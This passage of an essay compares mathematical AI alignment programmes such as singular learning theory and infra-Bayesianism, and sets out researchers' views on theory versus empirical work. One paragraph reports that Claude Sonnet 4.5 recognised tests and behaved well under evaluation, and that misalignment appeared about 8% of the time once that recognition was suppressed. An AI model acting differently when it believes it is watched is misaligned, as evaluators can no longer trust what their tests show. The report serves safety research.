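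### Something to measure

The need for a measurable quantity explains the uptake of singular learning theory well. Alignment researchers could not apply Watanabe's 2009 theory to large networks until an estimator for the local learning coefficient (LLC) appeared in 2023. That year, people outside Murfet's group were estimating learning coefficients at a hackathon. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than a comparison between programmes, because the mathematics hardly changed. But Timaeus also received its first funding in 2023, so the estimator may not be the only cause.

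Category theory is the exception. Researchers can estimate how sensitive a trained network is to its inputs and use the rule for combining errors to calculate a bound for a larger system. Apparently nobody has documented doing this with a categorical guarantee, perhaps because engineers can do it without category theory. But people use the LLC even though the UCLA group found that it ranked a model's components almost exactly as an older measure did. So experimenters will probably use a quantity that adds little new information if it comes with working software and a claim they want to test.

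Provability logic fits the explanation about subject matter, since it studies ideal provers and was never applied to neural networks. Category theory again does not fit, because *Backprop as Functor* described learning systems in 2017 but led to no documented safety work on a trained system. The explanation is also partly circular, because steps 3 to 5 all require networks.

Singular learning theory also studies an ideal, the Bayesian learner. Its advantage is that researchers can roughly sample what this learner would believe in the neighbourhood of a real network. There is no similar way to approximate an agent that searches through all proofs.

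### Maturity, translators and money

Maturity is the weakest of the five explanations. It helped singular learning theory, because the LLC estimator relies on a result that Watanabe published in 2013. But provability logic was decades old when MIRI took it up, and it is still at step 2. Heuristic arguments reached step 3 even though their definitions are still unfinished.

Singular learning theory also had good translators, but that alone doesn't explain its greater uptake, because infra-Bayesianism and provability logic had translators too. A translator can help experimenters find a tool only if the theory has produced one. In singular learning theory, Murfet knew the geometry and worked with a statistician, and Gietelink Oldenziel saw the connection with alignment. In infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy had worked on computer vision in industry, and Gelb and others wrote explanations for newcomers.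 In provability logic, Christiano co-wrote the FairBot paper and was working on language models at OpenAI by 2017.

The programmes' ages explain little of the difference, since the oldest is among those at step 2. Money explains part of the growth of singular learning theory, whose experimenters needed salaries and computing to get from a network with 3 million parameters to one with 9 billion. But category theory received £59 million from ARIA, several hundred times what Timaeus started with, and has no documented use on a trained network. Resolution's $160 million grant came after other groups had begun to use the tools.

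A commenter on *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* (2026), a LessWrong post by an academic mathematician, suggests another explanation, that many of the problems are ill-defined or too hard. Programs are so varied that little can be proved about them in general, and the tiling-agents work depended on such proofs. The explanation is plausible for tiling agents but not for FairBot and its relatives, because an algorithm can decide the outcome of their matches.

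### Four views of what mathematicians contribute

Geoffrey Irving and Jesse Hoogland think developers need theory to be confident in a very capable system before they build it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them. He doubts experiments will keep working as well "past human level", where people can no longer check a model's work. One of his examples is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When its developers also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving partly agreed, but he thinks the companies rely too much on that generalisation. He recalls having the same disagreement with Dario Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019.

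Hoogland compares AI to steam engines. After a boiler explosion on a steamboat killed ten people in Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. These remedies did not need thermodynamics, which came later and explained how engines worked. This weakens the comparison as an argument for theory, unless there is no chance to learn from the first accident, as Irving argues about AI. Developers will eventually notice and fix a model that turns out weaker than they intended, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligent model might leave nobody able to fix it.

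Levine thinks mathematicians can contribute mainly by defining and measuring the properties people want from AI. He wants systems whose workings people can understand, whose behaviour they can predictably adjust, and which interact well with people and with each other. He writes that defining and measuring these properties "seems within reach", though only with great mathematical effort. Irving also values skill at defining things, and calls it "definitional creativity".

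A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine describes, is a good argument for this view, although it belongs to none of the six programmes. It shows how to work out an agent's model of the world from its choices. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments. Treatment A can work only if a hidden switch is on, and treatment B only if it is off. Experimenters turn the switch on with probability $\alpha$ and tell the agent the value of $\alpha$. If the agent changes from B to A at $\alpha = 0.25$, then at that point it must consider them equally good:

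$$0.25\,p_A = 0.75\,p_B.$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the chances of a cure when the switch is in the right position, so the agent must believe that $p_A$ is three times $p_B$. With enough tests of this kind, experimenters can recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's goal. This works only if they already know the goal, the agent chooses nearly optimally under a wide range of changes, and its decisions don't alter the environment it is reasoning about.

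One objection is that useful measures can come before definitions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete about half the time, without defining an agent or a goal. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, raised a different objection in reply to the LessWrong post. He wrote that alignment is more a philosophical and conceptual problem than a mathematical one, and that pointing people at the parts that matter does not seem to work. If he is right, mathematicians could produce precise definitions of the wrong concepts.

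Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, comes closest to the view that alignment advances mainly through deep machine-learning expertise. His team studies what happens inside trained models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer these models completely. The team now chooses tasks on current models that would show real progress, and starts with the methods that take the least effort.

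Some of his best evidence comes from his own team's mistakes. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on such tasks instead of measuring how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

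Nanda also describes a case where a simple method worked. Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's internal activity, they found misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

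A mathematician could work in Nanda's way, and Nanda says it would be "fantastic" if singular learning theory produced a method that verifiably works. But his team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, while infra-Bayesianism took almost six years to produce its first working agents.

The fourth view is that use in current practice is the wrong test for foundational work. Someone who appears to be Richard Ngo makes this case in a long comment under Nanda's post; a reply calls him Richard, and he mentions his own theory of coalitional agency. He argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. He fears that younger researchers will stop trying to understand intelligence "before they even know what they've given up on". Kosoy gives similar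 reasons for leaving deep learning aside.

Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Someone else pointed out that curiosity had also driven the progress in AI that now worries people. The commenter answered that deep learning advanced by pausing the study of cognition and pursuing measurable performance instead, though he admitted that such explanations are easy to fit to the past.

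His examples are also weak because we already know that Newton and Darwin succeeded. The same argument would protect a theory that never produces results. Foundational work therefore needs another test, such as whether a definition implies good properties that nobody built into it, as the logical induction criterion does.

In practice, Ngo and Nanda disagree mostly about how much of the field should do undirected research. Nanda's team accepts that such research may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to do it, but thinks too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it.

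### Time, idealisation and tools

Irving and Nanda both think there may be little time left, but they draw opposite conclusions. Nanda gives this as a reason to work on current models. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, yet he favours theory. He argues that "the shallower the mathematics, the more likelihood there is of fast progress". He thinks some problems might take only six months or a year, given the right definitions and AI systems to do the proofs.

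The six programmes provide limited support for Ngo's argument. Singular learning theory spread quickly after 2023, but Watanabe and others had already spent many years on the theorems. ARC started with new definitions in 2022 and still has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Ngo's argument also depends on having enough time, because even if he is right about how great discoveries happen, a theory that takes twenty years to develop will not help with a system built in three.

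They also disagree about how far results carry over from simple or ideal cases. Nanda is wary even of very small language models, because their quirks may not appear in large ones. Irving hopes that a theory of alignment can ignore most details of a network, just as engineers can calculate how a steel beam will bend without a theory of atoms. But engineers have tested their calculations on real beams, and nobody can yet do the same for a theory of superintelligence. For now, researchers can only check whether theories of ideal learners hold for today's networks. Singular learning theory has passed some of these checks, such as part of the experiment with parentheses, but nobody has run any on the theorems about ideal provers.

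Nanda's test also applies to tools rather than theories. If reweighting the training data makes a reward model less biased, the tool has worked, whether or not Watanabe's theorems explain why, just as steam engines worked before anyone had a correct theory of heat. Hoogland also wants to establish that the theory itself predicts what ordinary networks do. A correct theory can have no users, so low uptake counts more against a theory's relevance to current systems than against its truth.

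### Six well-known cases

The two programmes above step 2 are also the only ones that both are mainly about networks and have their own quantity to estimate on them. This fits all six cases, but such a pattern is easy to find by chance. Six programmes form 15 possible pairs. If five irrelevant traits each belonged to a randomly chosen pair, there would be about a 29% chance that at least one belonged to exactly these two.

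The six programmes are also in this comparison because they became well known, which usually means that somebody wrote them up, defended them and found money for them. The comparison leaves out ideas that mathematicians tried for a few months and dropped. Including them would probably make the typical programme look less successful, and some of the five explanations might look different.

Mathematicians who joined empirical teams are missing too, because their work usually appears as part of a team's results and not as a mathematical programme. Irving says, for example, that Christiano and Alec Radford had tried training language models on human feedback at OpenAI by the summer of 2017, without success. The method later worked, and developers now commonly use it to train chatbots. Christiano's greatest influence on practice may therefore have come from work that belongs to none of the six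 programmes, although he helped start two of them.

More mathematicians are now moving to companies. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that some have left universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. They would make an imperfect comparison group, because many of them want to build AI that does mathematics. According to the LessWrong post, some leading mathematicians are joining OpenAI without considering the risk of extinction "for five minutes".

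A better comparison would follow mathematicians who all wanted to work on alignment, some of whom founded their own programmes while others joined empirical teams. Apparently nobody has made such a comparison. Without it, the six programmes show what happened to alignment research that began as mathematics, but not whether the same people would have achieved more by working on trained models from the start.
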